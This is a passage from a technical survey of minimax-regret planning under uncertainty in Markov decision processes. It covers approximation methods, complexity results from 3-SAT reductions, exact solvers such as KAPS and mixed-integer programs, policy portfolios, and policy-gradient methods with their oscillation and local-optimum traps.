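where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|U|$ the number of environments. The time to solve such a program can be exponential in its size. The total number of states isn't in this expression, so a large problem requires more of these programs but not larger ones. This makes the method practical for small $n$ on problems that are too big to solve as a single program. In their medical tests, the average time rose from 5 seconds with one-step options to 21 with two steps and 78 with three.

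The planner also saves time by discarding every action that isn't optimal in at least one listed environment. It found good policies in tests, but this shortcut can discard the action with the lowest maximum regret. Suppose there are two environments and three roads. The first road costs 0 in one environment and 10 in the other, the second costs 10 and 0, and the third costs 1 in both. The third road isn't optimal in either environment, so the planner discards it. Yet its maximum regret is 1, compared with 10 for either of the others and 5 for a random choice between them.

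### Tests in three simulated domains

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on problems with linked uncertainty, where they had never claimed it was exact. The withdrawn claim therefore doesn't affect these results, but the tests didn't measure how often the algorithm errs when the parameters are independent.

In the medical problems, a planner chooses among three treatments each day for a patient whose health has 20 levels. Each environment is a type of patient who responds differently to the treatments. The penalty depends on the patient's health on the last day and is large for the lowest level. In the disaster-rescue problems, an agent crosses a grid containing swamps and obstacles, and knows only which regions might contain them. In the underwater glider problems, a glider crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. The environments are hourly forecasts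 of the ocean currents, so the current in one cell is a strong clue to the currents nearby.

The planner had 15 sampled environments in the first two domains and 12 forecasts in the third. The researchers generated 250 medical problems, and 25 problems of each size in the other domains. They included a method's results only if it took less than 600 seconds on average. They measured each policy's maximum regret on the environments used for planning and on a test set of 100 others.

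In the table below, the first number is for the planning environments and the second is for the test set. Each figure is a method's maximum regret divided by that of the worst method on the same problem, averaged over problems, so lower is better. Options are deterministic unless marked otherwise. The three simple methods are maximin planning, planning for the average of the environments, and choosing the best policy from those that are each optimal for one environment. The last row is an earlier approximation that compares each action only with the alternative that has the lowest immediate cost.

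| Method | Medical | Disaster rescue | Glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step options | 0.596 / 0.674 | 0.576 / 0.601 | 0.590 / 0.715 |
| Two-step options | 0.538 / 0.636 | 0.340 / 0.410 | 0.537 / 0.679 |
| Three-step options | 0.497 / 0.625 | 0.297 / 0.348 | 0.504 / 0.652 |
| One-step options, randomised | 0.529 / 0.574 | 0.353 / 0.389 | 0.557 / 0.680 |
| Best result of three simple methods | 0.557 / 0.677 | 0.578 / 0.626 | 0.566 / 0.688 |
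| Earlier approximation, one step | 0.906 / 0.870 | 0.840 / 0.826 | 0.813 / 0.849 |

The basic algorithm, with deterministic one-step options, easily beat the earlier approximation. But on the planning environments it was slightly worse than the best simple method in the medical and glider domains and practically level with it in disaster rescue. The advantage came from longer options or from randomising. Three-step options had the lowest regret in all three domains on the planning environments, and in disaster rescue their regret was roughly half that of one-step options.

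The results were less clear on environments the planner hadn't seen. In the glider domain, three-step options scored 0.652 and the best simple method 0.688, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Rigter and colleagues recommend longer deterministic options because randomised ones quickly become too slow as $n$ grows. In the medical domain, though, randomised one-step options did best, scoring 0.574 against 0.625 for three-step options, and took about 5 seconds instead of 78.

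They also ran an exact method that finds the best deterministic policy without memory. It performed well on small problems but was too slow for the medical ones. Options with larger $n$ beat it, even though they minimise only an upper bound. Rigter and colleagues attribute this to memory, since an agent partway through an option can base its actions on where the option began and how many steps have passed. Longer options therefore help both by restricting nature and by allowing better policies, and the tests don't separate the two effects.

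The figures are relative to the worst method, so they also don't show how close any policy came to the true minimax regret. A score of 0.297 could be nearly optimal or far from it.

Rigter says the main barrier to longer options and larger problems is having to solve the program for every option. He suggests a version for neural networks that avoids this, but doesn't test it. It would first train a network to estimate the best achievable cost for each value of the unknown parameters, then train a policy by reinforcement learning on each action's largest gap across those values. This version goes back to letting nature choose again at every step, so it would have the same overcounting that made the driver take the safe road.

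## Solving small problems exactly, and the limits from complexity theory

Backward planning only approximates minimax regret, so a planner who wants the true optimum has to compare whole policies. Even small problems have too many policies to try one by one. For example, a disaster-rescue problem with 32 states and eight actions has about $10^{28}$ deterministic memoryless policies. An exact solver found the best of these and proved it optimal in about a second. Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that any solver can do this on every problem.

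### NP-hardness

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that fast algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a fast algorithm can check, even if nobody knows how to find the proof quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every question in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers use a reduction, which is a fast algorithm that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. Most researchers expect that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, but this is true only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved.

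### From a logic puzzle to a planning problem

A common starting point for reductions is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

$$(a\lor b\lor c)\land(\lnot a\lor\lnot b\lor d).$$

Each bracket is a clause. For this formula to be true, at least one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ must be true, and in addition $a$ must be false, or $b$ must be false, or $d$ must be true.

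Lutz and colleagues turn such a formula into an uncertain MDP with one state per variable and one environment per clause. The agent visits the variables in order and at each one chooses action 1 for true or action 0 for false. If its choice satisfies the environment's clause, it earns a reward of 1 and the run ends. Otherwise it moves on to the next variable. If none of its choices satisfies the clause, it earns nothing.

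| State | Environment for the first clause | Environment for the second clause |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 earns the reward, 0 moves on | 0 earns the reward, 1 moves on |
| $b$ | 1 earns the reward, 0 moves on | 0 earns the reward, 1 moves on |
| $c$ | 1 earns the reward, 0 moves on | Both move on |
| $d$ | Both end with nothing | 1 earns the reward, 0 ends with nothing |

A deterministic memoryless policy fixes one truth value for each variable and uses it in both environments. The highest expected return in each environment is 1, because a policy made for a single clause can always satisfy it. A policy's regret is therefore 0 in the environments whose clauses it satisfies and 1 in the others.

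If the policy makes only the variable $a$ true, it earns the reward in state $a$ in the first environment and in state $b$ in the second, so its maximum regret is 0. If it makes only $a$ and $b$ true, it passes through all four states in the second environment without a reward, so its maximum regret is 1.

A policy with zero maximum regret therefore exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Encoding a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses takes only $n+2$ states, two actions and $m$ environments, so a fast algorithm for minimax regret would also solve 3-SAT fast.

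The proof adds up rewards without discounting, although Lutz and colleagues define their problem with a discount factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the smallest maximum regret in the example is 0.1 instead of 0, because the two clauses require opposite actions in state $a$ and the reward for at least one of them comes a step later. Setting the reward to $1/0.9$ in the second state, $1/0.9^2$ in the third and so on repairs the proof, because every satisfied clause is then worth exactly 1 again.

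The reduction also works for random policies, because a random policy has zero regret only if every assignment it might produce satisfies the whole formula. But randomising can greatly lower the maximum regret. Consider the formula made of all eight possible clauses on three variables. Every assignment violates one of them, so every deterministic policy has a maximum regret of 1. A policy that flips a fair coin in each state violates any given clause with probability 1/8, so its maximum regret is 1/8. The reduction therefore shows that it is hard to tell whether a zero-regret policy exists, but it does not show that it is hard to find a random policy with fairly low regret.

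When the environments are given as a list, finding a policy that minimises maximum regret is harder than computing the maximum regret of a given policy. The second task requires only the policy's value and the best possible value in each environment, and a planner can compute both in polynomial time.

### When only the rewards are unknown

The reduction needs environments with different transitions. If the transitions are known and the rewards come from a finite list, a linear program finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time. This is the first step of constraint generation, with the whole list included from the start.

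Deterministic policies remain hard to optimise even then. In *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Mastin, Jaillet and Chin study problems such as finding a route, where a planner picks a set of items with unknown costs. For most such problems that are easy with known costs, finding the best deterministic choice under minimax regret is NP-hard, whether the costs come from a list or from independent ranges. They prove that the best randomised choice can be found in polynomial time for all problems that are easy with known costs. They also show that randomising reduces the maximum regret by at most half with ranges, and by at most a fraction $1-1/k$ with a list of $k$ cost scenarios. In the earlier example with roads C, D and E, randomising lowered the maximum regret from 8 to 7.2.

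The problem becomes hard again when the outcomes of actions are random. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard in MDPs even if only the rewards are unknown. In the route problem, a comparison route either uses a road or doesn't. The driver's regret is largest when the roads on the comparison route are fast and all others are slow, so finding the worst case is an ordinary shortest-path problem. In an MDP, the comparator might take an action 0.4 times per run on average. Whether a high or a low reward for that action increases regret depends on whether the agent's policy takes it more or less often than the comparator does, so the planner can't determine the worst rewards without knowing exactly how often the comparator takes each action.

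Searching for the worst reward function is therefore also hard. If an exact search were fast, a cutting-plane method, a relative of constraint generation, could use it to find the best randomised policy in polynomial time.

Xu and Mannor also proposed algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions. If the set of possible reward functions has few extreme points, the planner can list them all and solve one linear program. It also helps if there are few nondominated policies, meaning policies that are optimal for at least one possible reward function. The comparator is always one of these, so the planner can find the worst rewards against each in turn with an ordinary linear program. Regan and Boutilier developed this method in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, and *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) replaced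 the linear programs used to find the nondominated policies with a direct test of when each policy is optimal. However, Regan and Boutilier say in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* that there are usually enough nondominated policies to cancel most of the benefit, so they keep only some of them and accept an approximation.

Maximin is much easier in this setting. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, consider an opponent who can change the parameters of only a limited number of states, which links the states and so breaks rectangularity. They prove that finding the maximin policy still takes polynomial time if only the rewards can change and the sets of possible rewards are easy to optimise over, but is NP-hard if the transition probabilities can change too. So the comparator makes minimax regret hard to optimise when only the rewards are unknown,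 while linked, unknown transitions make even the worst-case value hard to optimise.

### When the transition probabilities lie in ranges

Engelen and colleagues study transition probabilities that can take any value in a continuous set. In this setting, checking a single policy is already hard, even if the uncertainty is rectangular and the agent can never return to an earlier state.

Their proof again starts from 3-SAT, but this time nature chooses the true and false values. Each appearance of a variable in the formula becomes a separate unknown transition, so nature could make $a$ true in one clause and false in another. The proof uses two policies that encounter the same transitions. One succeeds if every clause contains a true literal, which adds 1 to the gap between the policies' values. The other picks one of the $n$ variables at random and checks whether all its copies agree, which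 adds the share of consistent variables. The gap reaches 2 only if nature satisfies the formula with consistent values. Otherwise it is at most $2-1/n$. Engelen and colleagues then modify the MDP so that the first policy is optimal in every environment, which makes the gap equal to the second policy's regret plus a known constant.

Rectangularity does help if two given policies share no uncertain choice. The planner can then find the best case for one and the worst case for the other separately, in polynomial time.

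Several of their results involve kinds of question that nobody has shown to belong to NP:

- **coNP** is the mirror image of NP, with quickly checkable proofs for "no" instead of "yes". To prove that a policy's maximum regret is *not* below some limit, it is enough to give one bad environment. If no shared uncertain choice lies on a loop, an extreme environment always serves when comparing two policies, so the proof is short.
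- **The square-root-sum problem** asks whether a sum of square roots is at most a given number. This sounds trivial, but two sums can agree to many decimal places, and nobody has shown that a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell them apart. The problem arises here because loops can put the worst environment at an irrational value, such as $4-2\sqrt3$ in the earlier dead-end example.
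- **$\forall\mathbb{R}$** contains questions about whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real values of its variables. If uncertain transitions can share parameters, a chain of steps with survival probabilities $p$, $p$ and $q$ has a total survival probability of $p^2q$. By combining such chains, an MDP can encode any polynomial, and checking a policy's regret can amount to checking that the polynomial is never positive.
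- **$\exists\forall\mathbb{R}$** contains questions about whether some real numbers make a polynomial condition hold for all values of the remaining variables. Minimax regret has this form: the planner needs action probabilities that keep regret low in every environment. **$\Sigma_2^p$** has the same "some choice works against every reply" structure, but with yes-or-no variables.

A computer can answer all of these questions with a polynomial amount of memory, although it may need exponential time. In the table below, a problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every problem in it.

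| Unknown quantities | Checking one policy | Finding the best randomised policy | Finding the best deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from a finite list | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Rewards from a set with many extreme points | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Transitions from a finite list | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Transitions in independent ranges | coNP-hard | NP-hard and coNP-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete without loops |
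| Transitions in linked ranges | $\forall\mathbb{R}$-complete | $\forall\mathbb{R}$-hard | At least as hard as with independent ranges |

For independent ranges, Engelen and colleagues note that the complexity results for randomised and deterministic policies do not imply each other. In their $\Sigma_2^p$ construction, a randomised policy can have lower maximum regret than every deterministic policy, so they needed a separate proof that finding the best randomised policy is NP-hard. The exact complexity of finding the best randomised policy is still unknown for both kinds of range.

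### What hardness does not show

These theorems are about solving the worst instances exactly. An NP-hard problem can have many instances that a good solver finishes in seconds, and nobody has shown that practical planning problems resemble encoded logic formulas. In the NP-hardness proof for randomised policies under independent ranges, the difference between "yes" and "no" can shrink like $2^{-n}$, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast method with a small error.

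All the hardness results would be much weaker if P equalled NP. There would then be fast algorithms for 3-SAT and for every problem in $\Sigma_2^p$. Problems complete for $\forall\mathbb{R}$ might still be hard, because nobody knows whether P = NP would make that class easy.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, was that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. If it were true, minimax regret over deterministic policies would need exponential time in the number of states, because the reduction of Lutz and colleagues uses only two more states than variables. However, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The NP-hardness results are unaffected, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential without being polynomial. The refutation also doesn't directly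 provide a faster planner, because the reduction turns formulas into planning problems and not the other way round.

### A mixed-integer program

Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, wrote minimax regret over a list of environments as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \delta\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ V^{*}_{u}-V^{\pi}_{u}\quad\text{for every listed }u$$

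The planner computes each $V^*_u$ beforehand by ordinary planning. The difficulty is $V^\pi_u$, because the value of a state includes products $\pi(a\mid s)\,q$, where $q$ is the value of taking the action and then following the policy. Both factors are unknown, so the problem isn't linear.

For a deterministic policy, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is 0 or 1, and three linear constraints can replace the product by a new variable $w$:

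$$w\le q,\qquad w\le M\,\pi(a\mid s),\qquad w\ge q-M\,(1-\pi(a\mid s))$$

Here $M$ is larger than any possible value, and values are assumed to be non-negative. If the policy takes the action, the constraints force $w=q$. If it doesn't, they require $w \le 0$, and making $w$ negative never helps, because a higher value means less regret. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve exactly given enough time.

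For a randomised policy, the program is only approximate. Ahmed and colleagues rewrite the product as a difference of two squares,

$$\pi q=\left(\frac{q+\pi}{2}\right)^2-\left(\frac{q-\pi}{2}\right)^2,$$

and replace each square by a series of straight segments. They give a bound on the resulting error in regret, and adding segments reduces it, but also makes the program larger.

Running times rose steeply with the size of the problem. Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, timed both versions on disaster-rescue grids with 15 sampled environments:

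| States | Deterministic policies | Randomised policies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.12 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 12 | 27 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 16 | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 24 | One-hour limit | One-hour limit |

On grids with more than 24 states, the randomised version couldn't get within 5% of the optimum in an hour.

An exact solution for the listed environments may also not be the best one for other environments. Ahmed and colleagues chose environments whose optimal policies disagreed as much as possible. On a 4 × 4 grid, the maximum regret on 15 environments chosen this way was within 10% of the maximum on a test set of 250. But a local search, which repeatedly improves the policy at one time step while keeping the rest fixed, had lower regret on the test environments than either version of the program at every grid size. It took five and a half minutes for 100 states. They ran the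 search from ten random starting policies and kept the best result, which may explain part of its advantage.

### Branch and bound

KAPS, the exact solver from Lutz and colleagues, searches directly over deterministic memoryless policies. It keeps the best policy found so far and a queue of partial policies, each of which requires some actions and forbids others. For each partial policy it takes these steps:

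1. Solve every environment separately under the restrictions, and find how far each best value falls below the unrestricted best. The largest shortfall is a lower bound on the regret of any policy that obeys the restrictions.
2. If this bound is no better than the regret of the best policy so far, discard the whole branch.
3. Otherwise, average the environments, find the best policy for the average, and test it as a new candidate.
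4. Pick the undecided state that this policy visits most. Create one branch that requires the policy's action there and another that forbids it.

The lower bound is optimistic because it lets each environment have its own policy. In the logic example, suppose a branch makes $a$ and $b$ true and $d$ false. The best value in the second environment is then 0 instead of 1, so the bound is 1, and KAPS can discard the branch without choosing a value for $c$. If the branch fixes only $a$ and $b$, the bound is still 0, because setting $d$ to true could satisfy the second clause. On some formulas, the search may have to explore a huge number of such branches before the bound becomes useful.

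Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with the mixed-integer program on 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes per problem on a laptop. KAPS proved optimality on nine (69%) and the mixed-integer program on three (23%). The table gives the maximum regret each method reached on seven of these problems, and how close it came to proving that value optimal. A gap of 14% means the true minimum could be up to 14% lower.

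| Problem | States | Environments | Mixed-integer program | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance, small | 6 | 18 | 555, proved in under 1 s | 555, proved in under 1 s |
| Maintenance, large | 501 | 18 | 59.9, gap 98% | 59.9, proved in 9 s |
| Disaster rescue | 32 | 12 | 0.56, no bound | 0.34, proved in 1 s |
| Disaster rescue, large | 100 | 20 | 9.28, no bound | 1.06, gap 14% |
| *Frozen Lake*, 5 × 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.83, proved in 202 s | 0.83, proved in 91 s |
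| *Frozen Lake*, 8 × 8 | 64 | 5 | 0.84, gap 23% | 0.84, gap 20% |
| *Taxi* | 501 | 6 | 21.3, no bound | 12.5, proved in 197 s |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. KAPS took nine seconds on a maintenance problem with 501 states but couldn't finish *Frozen Lake*, which has 36. In the maintenance problems, only repair and replacement costs vary, and some policy that is optimal for one environment also has the smallest maximum regret. In *Frozen Lake*, an agent on slippery ice has to avoid holes, and different layouts can require opposite moves. KAPS doesn't always do better than the mixed-integer program, which found policies with slightly lower regret and had smaller gaps on the 6 × 6 and 7 × 7 lakes.

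Proven optima also help to judge the approximate methods. The tests by Rigter and colleagues didn't show how close their three-step options came to the minimum possible regret. Lutz and colleagues ran a version of that method restricted to memoryless policies, and it matched the optimum on six of the nine problems that KAPS solved. Its maximum regret on the other three was about 10% above the minimum (the 5 × 5 lake), 68% above it (disaster rescue), and three times the minimum (*Taxi*). The restriction may have worsened these results, since the original method allows policies with memory.

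### Preparing several policies

Sometimes the planner doesn't have to rely on a single policy. A rescue team may learn which routes are blocked just before it sets out, but have time to train for only a few plans. Lutz and colleagues therefore look for the best set of $k$ policies when the agent learns the true environment before acting:

$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k}\ \max_{u}\ \min_{i}\left(V^{*}_{u}-V^{\pi_i}_{u}\right)$$

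KAPS solves this by adding an outer search that divides the environments into $k$ groups, while the inner search finds a minimax-regret policy for each group. The problem is NP-hard for $k=1$, and therefore in general, but the outer search can separate environments that need conflicting actions. With two policies, KAPS solved every maintenance problem tested, with up to 501 states or 100 environments, in about 100 seconds or less.

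In all six of their domains, the largest drop in regret came from adding a second policy. In the smallest *Frozen Lake* problem, an extreme case, reaching the goal is worth 1 and the best single policy has a maximum regret of 1.00, so it fails almost completely in at least one of the seven layouts. One layout has a hole to the left of the goal and another has a hole above it. With two policies, the maximum regret falls to zero.

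The earlier example of the slipping machine part shows the same pattern. With one setting, 1/2, the maximum regret is 1/4. Two settings, 1/4 and 3/4, reduce it to 1/16, because the engineer can always pick one within 1/4 of the true slip. The second setting therefore cuts the maximum regret by 3/16, and a third can cut it by at most the remaining 1/16.

Engelen and colleagues also find the largest drop at two policies, in simulations of a data centre's cooling and of a drone flying in uncertain wind. They start from the 100 cells described earlier, find an optimal policy for the middle of each, and group policies that have similar regrets across the cells. They then keep one policy from each group. The table gives the largest regret they found in 1,000 sampled environments, averaged over three samples:

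| Problem | One policy | Two policies | Three policies | Ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, small | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Drone, medium | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Drone, large | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Data centre | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.82 | 0.80 |

These portfolios aren't optimal, and the single policy in the first column isn't necessarily the best one. For the small drone problem, another policy had an estimated maximum regret of 0.039, by a cell-based measure that usually gives higher estimates than sampling. The two-policy portfolio's maximum regret is only about 0.007 lower than that, while adding a third policy lowers it by a further 0.014. In the other three problems, adding a second policy lowers maximum regret by much more, so the general pattern there doesn't depend on whether the single policy is the best one.

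Engelen and colleagues' agent also isn't told beforehand which environment it is in. It has to try the prepared policies to find the best one, and their regret figures don't include any reward lost during these trials. They tested a standard bandit algorithm, which balances trying uncertain options against using the one that looks best. After 10,000 trial runs of 100 steps each, it had identified the best of ten policies for the data centre in only about half the tests. The policies it recommended in the other tests were nearly as good, but an agent that gets only one attempt can't use this method.

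## Following the gradient of worst-case regret

KAPS and the mixed-integer programs pick an action for every state in a table, which is impractical when a neural network steers a car from camera images. A designer would normally train such a network with a policy gradient. Belaire and colleagues call this infeasible for regret because it would require a combinatorial number of simulated runs, which is their third obstacle.

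The gradient of a maximum doesn't depend on all the options that the maximum is taken over. This matters because there can be too many to simulate after every change to the policy. Suppose an agent moves on a grid, and the adversary can report its position as the true cell or any of the eight cells around it. Over ten steps there are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of reports. At a thousand simulated runs per second, running each sequence once would take 40 days, and the designer would have to start again whenever the policy changed.

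### One worst case is enough

Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, and suppose for now that the comparator $C_u$ doesn't depend on the policy. Maximum regret is then

$$M(\theta)=\max_u\left[C_u-V_u(\theta)\right].$$

Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, gives the gradient of such a maximum. In the version used by Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, it has four conditions:

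- The set of cases is compact, which for a set of numbers means closed and bounded. Any finite list qualifies.
- Regret varies continuously with the parameters and the case together.
- In every case, regret is smooth in the parameters, so its gradient can't change faster than some fixed rate.
- That gradient varies continuously with the case.

If a single case $u^*$ has the largest regret, the theorem gives

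$$\nabla M(\theta)=\nabla\left[C_{u^*}-V_{u^*}(\theta)\right]=-\nabla V_{u^*}(\theta).$$

The gradient of worst-case regret is minus the ordinary policy gradient in the worst case. In a finite list of cases, the worst case has more regret than any other by some margin, so it is still the worst after a small enough change in the parameters, and the other cases don't affect the gradient. In a continuous set, the worst case may shift slightly, but the shift changes regret too little to affect the gradient.

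The usual policy-gradient formula still applies against an observation adversary $\mu$, as long as $\mu$ chooses each observation in the simulated runs. The adversary's choices and the environment's transitions affect the probability of a run, but they don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the derivative. The designer can simulate a thousand runs against the worst adversary and average the results, as in ordinary training. The accuracy depends on how much those runs vary, not on the billions of sequences the adversary didn't choose. Belaire and colleagues derive a gradient of the same form for training an adversary against fixed agents.

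Finding the worst adversary doesn't require enumeration either, because that adversary is the solution of an MDP. For the ten-step task, working backward from the last step takes 90 comparisons per state.

The smoothness condition excludes some policies. If a network always takes its highest-scoring action, a tiny change in the parameters can switch the action and make the value jump. A network that gives each action a probability avoids this if the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters.

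### What happens to the comparator

Although the comparator drops out of the gradient, it still determines which case is the worst. In the first example of two environments, action 1 earned 10 in A and 1 in B, while action 2 earned 4 and 2. An agent that plays action 1 with probability $q$ earns $4+6q$ in A and $2-q$ in B. It always earns less in B, so a maximin learner follows the ordinary policy gradient from B, which lowers $q$. At $q=0.5$, the regret is 3 in A but only 0.5 in B, so a minimax-regret learner follows the ordinary policy gradient from A, which raises $q$.

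Belaire and colleagues' comparator is the policy's own value without an attack, which does depend on $\theta$. The gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla\left[V^{\pi}(z_0)-V^{\pi,\mu^*}(z_0)\right]=\nabla V^{\pi}(z_0)-\nabla V^{\pi,\mu^*}(z_0)$$

The designer needs one batch of runs without an attack and another under the worst attack. This doubles the number of simulations, but the total is still far below 3.5 billion.

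To reduce regret, the learner moves against this gradient. This raises the value under attack but lowers the unattacked value, so training can drift toward useless policies. Adding the unattacked value to the objective removes the downward push on it if the weight on regret is at most 1. The same two batches are enough to estimate the new gradient.

### A new search after every update

To use the formula, the designer must first find the worst case $u^*$, which can change whenever the policy does. If training takes 10,000 updates and each needs a search of a million simulated steps, the searches alone take ten billion steps. Starting each search from the previous worst case can save time, but the new one may be far from it.

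When the environment is unknown, a single search for the worst case can be intractable. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, consider transition probabilities that are linked across states, for which even finding a policy's lowest value is NP-hard. They offer a slow search that adds random noise to its gradient steps to escape local optima and eventually find the true worst case, and a faster one whose error grows with how far the uncertainty is from being rectangular. Regret is harder still, since Engelen and colleagues proved that finding its worst case is hard even under rectangular uncertainty.

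If the search returns a case $\hat u$ that isn't the worst, the learner's gradient step reduces the regret in $\hat u$, which is only a lower bound on maximum regret. In the example, if the search always returns B, the learner lowers $q$ from 0.5 to 0. The measured regret falls from 0.5 to 0, but the maximum regret, which is in A, rises from 3 to 6.

Small errors in the search do less harm. If the search may return any environment whose regret is within 0.06 of the largest, it can return B by mistake only when $q$ is above about 0.849. With small steps, the error therefore can't push maximum regret much above 0.91, compared with its minimum of 0.857.

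In *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022) use this idea to save computation when optimising worst-case value. Their algorithm accepts rough searches early in training, then multiplies the permitted error by at most the discount factor after every update. With a discount factor of 0.99, the permitted error falls to 1% of its initial size within 459 updates. They chose this design over alternating single updates to the policy and the adversary because that approach, though faster, is prone to oscillation.

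### The kink where the worst case switches

Even a perfect search leaves a difficulty when two cases tie for the worst. In the example, maximum regret is

$$M(q)=\max\left(6(1-q),\,q\right).$$

Worst-case regret has slope $-6$ where A is the worst environment and $+1$ where B is. The two lines meet at $q=6/7$, where worst-case regret is lowest. It has no gradient there, but Danskin's theorem gives a set of subgradients, which contains the gradients of all the tied cases and every weighted average of them. Here the set is every number from $-6$ to $+1$. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and most related work handle such points by using the ordinary policy gradient from one worst case as a subgradient.

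Zero is in the set, so $q=6/7$ is a stationary point, where no small change in $q$ reduces worst-case regret to first order. But a learner that uses one environment at a time always gets a gradient of $-6$ or $+1$. Its steps therefore stay large however close it gets to $q=6/7$, whereas on a smooth objective the steps shrink as the gradient shrinks near the minimum.

With a step size of 0.02, the learner raises $q$ by 0.12 when A is worst and lowers it by 0.02 when B is. Starting from 0.5, $q$ goes to 0.62, 0.74 and 0.86, just past the minimum, and then drops to 0.84. From there it repeats a cycle of seven updates forever, rising to 0.96 in one update and falling back to 0.84 over the next six.

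| Method | Final $q$ | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step size of 0.02 | Cycles between 0.84 and 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
| Average $q$ over that cycle | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fixed step size of 0.002 | Cycles between 0.856 and 0.868 | 0.858 to 0.868 |
| Average $q$ over that cycle | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| Step size starts at 0.02 and halves after every update | Approaches 0.74 | Approaches 1.56 |
| Exact minimum | 0.857 | 0.857 |

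Averaging stops the movement but doesn't remove the error, because the learner spends more of the cycle above 6/7 than below it. A step size ten times smaller makes the error roughly ten times smaller, but the learner needs 30 updates instead of three to first reach the minimum. Shrinking the steps over time also works, as long as they don't shrink too fast. If they halve at every update, the learner stops before it reaches the minimum, because the steps add up to only 0.24. If the step size is 0.02 divided by the square root of the number of updates, the steps can cover any distance, and after 10,000 updates the learner stays within about 0.0012 of the minimum regret.

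In each cycle, A is the worst environment once and B six times. Nature's best random mixture has the same proportions, 1/7 and 6/7, and leaves the agent indifferent between its two actions. The designer could therefore use the frequencies in the oscillation to weight the two gradients so that they sum to zero.

In a one-step problem, averaging several values of $q$ also averages their regrets in each environment. In longer tasks, however, averaging the action probabilities or the network's parameters can produce a policy unlike any of the originals. It is safer to save several policies and pick one at random before each run, because the regret of this mixture in any environment is the average of the policies' regrets there.

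### Traps in worst-case value

Oscillation is a fairly mild problem because small steps keep the learner close to a stationary point. A more serious problem arises if the stationary point is a bad policy.

In a single known MDP, every stationary point is a best policy if the agent can start in any state and the designer can adjust the action probabilities in each state separately, both fairly mild conditions. Researchers call this property gradient dominance. Wang and colleagues claimed in 2022 that worst-case value has a version of it for any compact set of transition probabilities, rectangular or not. Li, Kuhn and Sutter claimed a similar guarantee for their complete algorithm, and *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) claimed one for softmax policies, which turn adjustable scores into action probabilities.

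The general claim is false. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found a problem with just two environments in which a poor policy is better than all its close neighbours. Kitamura and colleagues followed with a simpler example, which has two ordinary rooms and a costly one. In environment 1, the actions lead to these rooms:

| Current room | Action 1 | Action 2 |
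|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | Room 1 | Costly room |
| Room 2 | Room 1 | Room 2 |

From the costly room, the agent receives a reward of −1 and goes to room 2. Environment 2 is the same except that rooms 1 and 2 are swapped. The agent starts in each ordinary room with probability 0.45 and in the costly room with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that always takes action 1 never moves into the costly room, so it incurs the cost only if it starts there. Its expected cost is 0.1 in both environments. An agent that always takes action 2 also incurs the cost if it starts in the wrong ordinary room, so its expected cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$ in both.

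Suppose the second agent starts taking action 1 in room 1 with probability 1%. In environment 1, this slightly delays a move to the costly room and lowers the cost by about 0.0004. In environment 2, where room 1 is the safe place to stay, it moves the agent toward the costly room and raises the cost by about 0.07, so the worst-case cost rises. A small change in room 2 has the same effect with the environments reversed, and changing the policy in both rooms doesn't help either. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently small step size $\eta$, a learner that starts at this policy never moves any action probability by more than $3\eta$.

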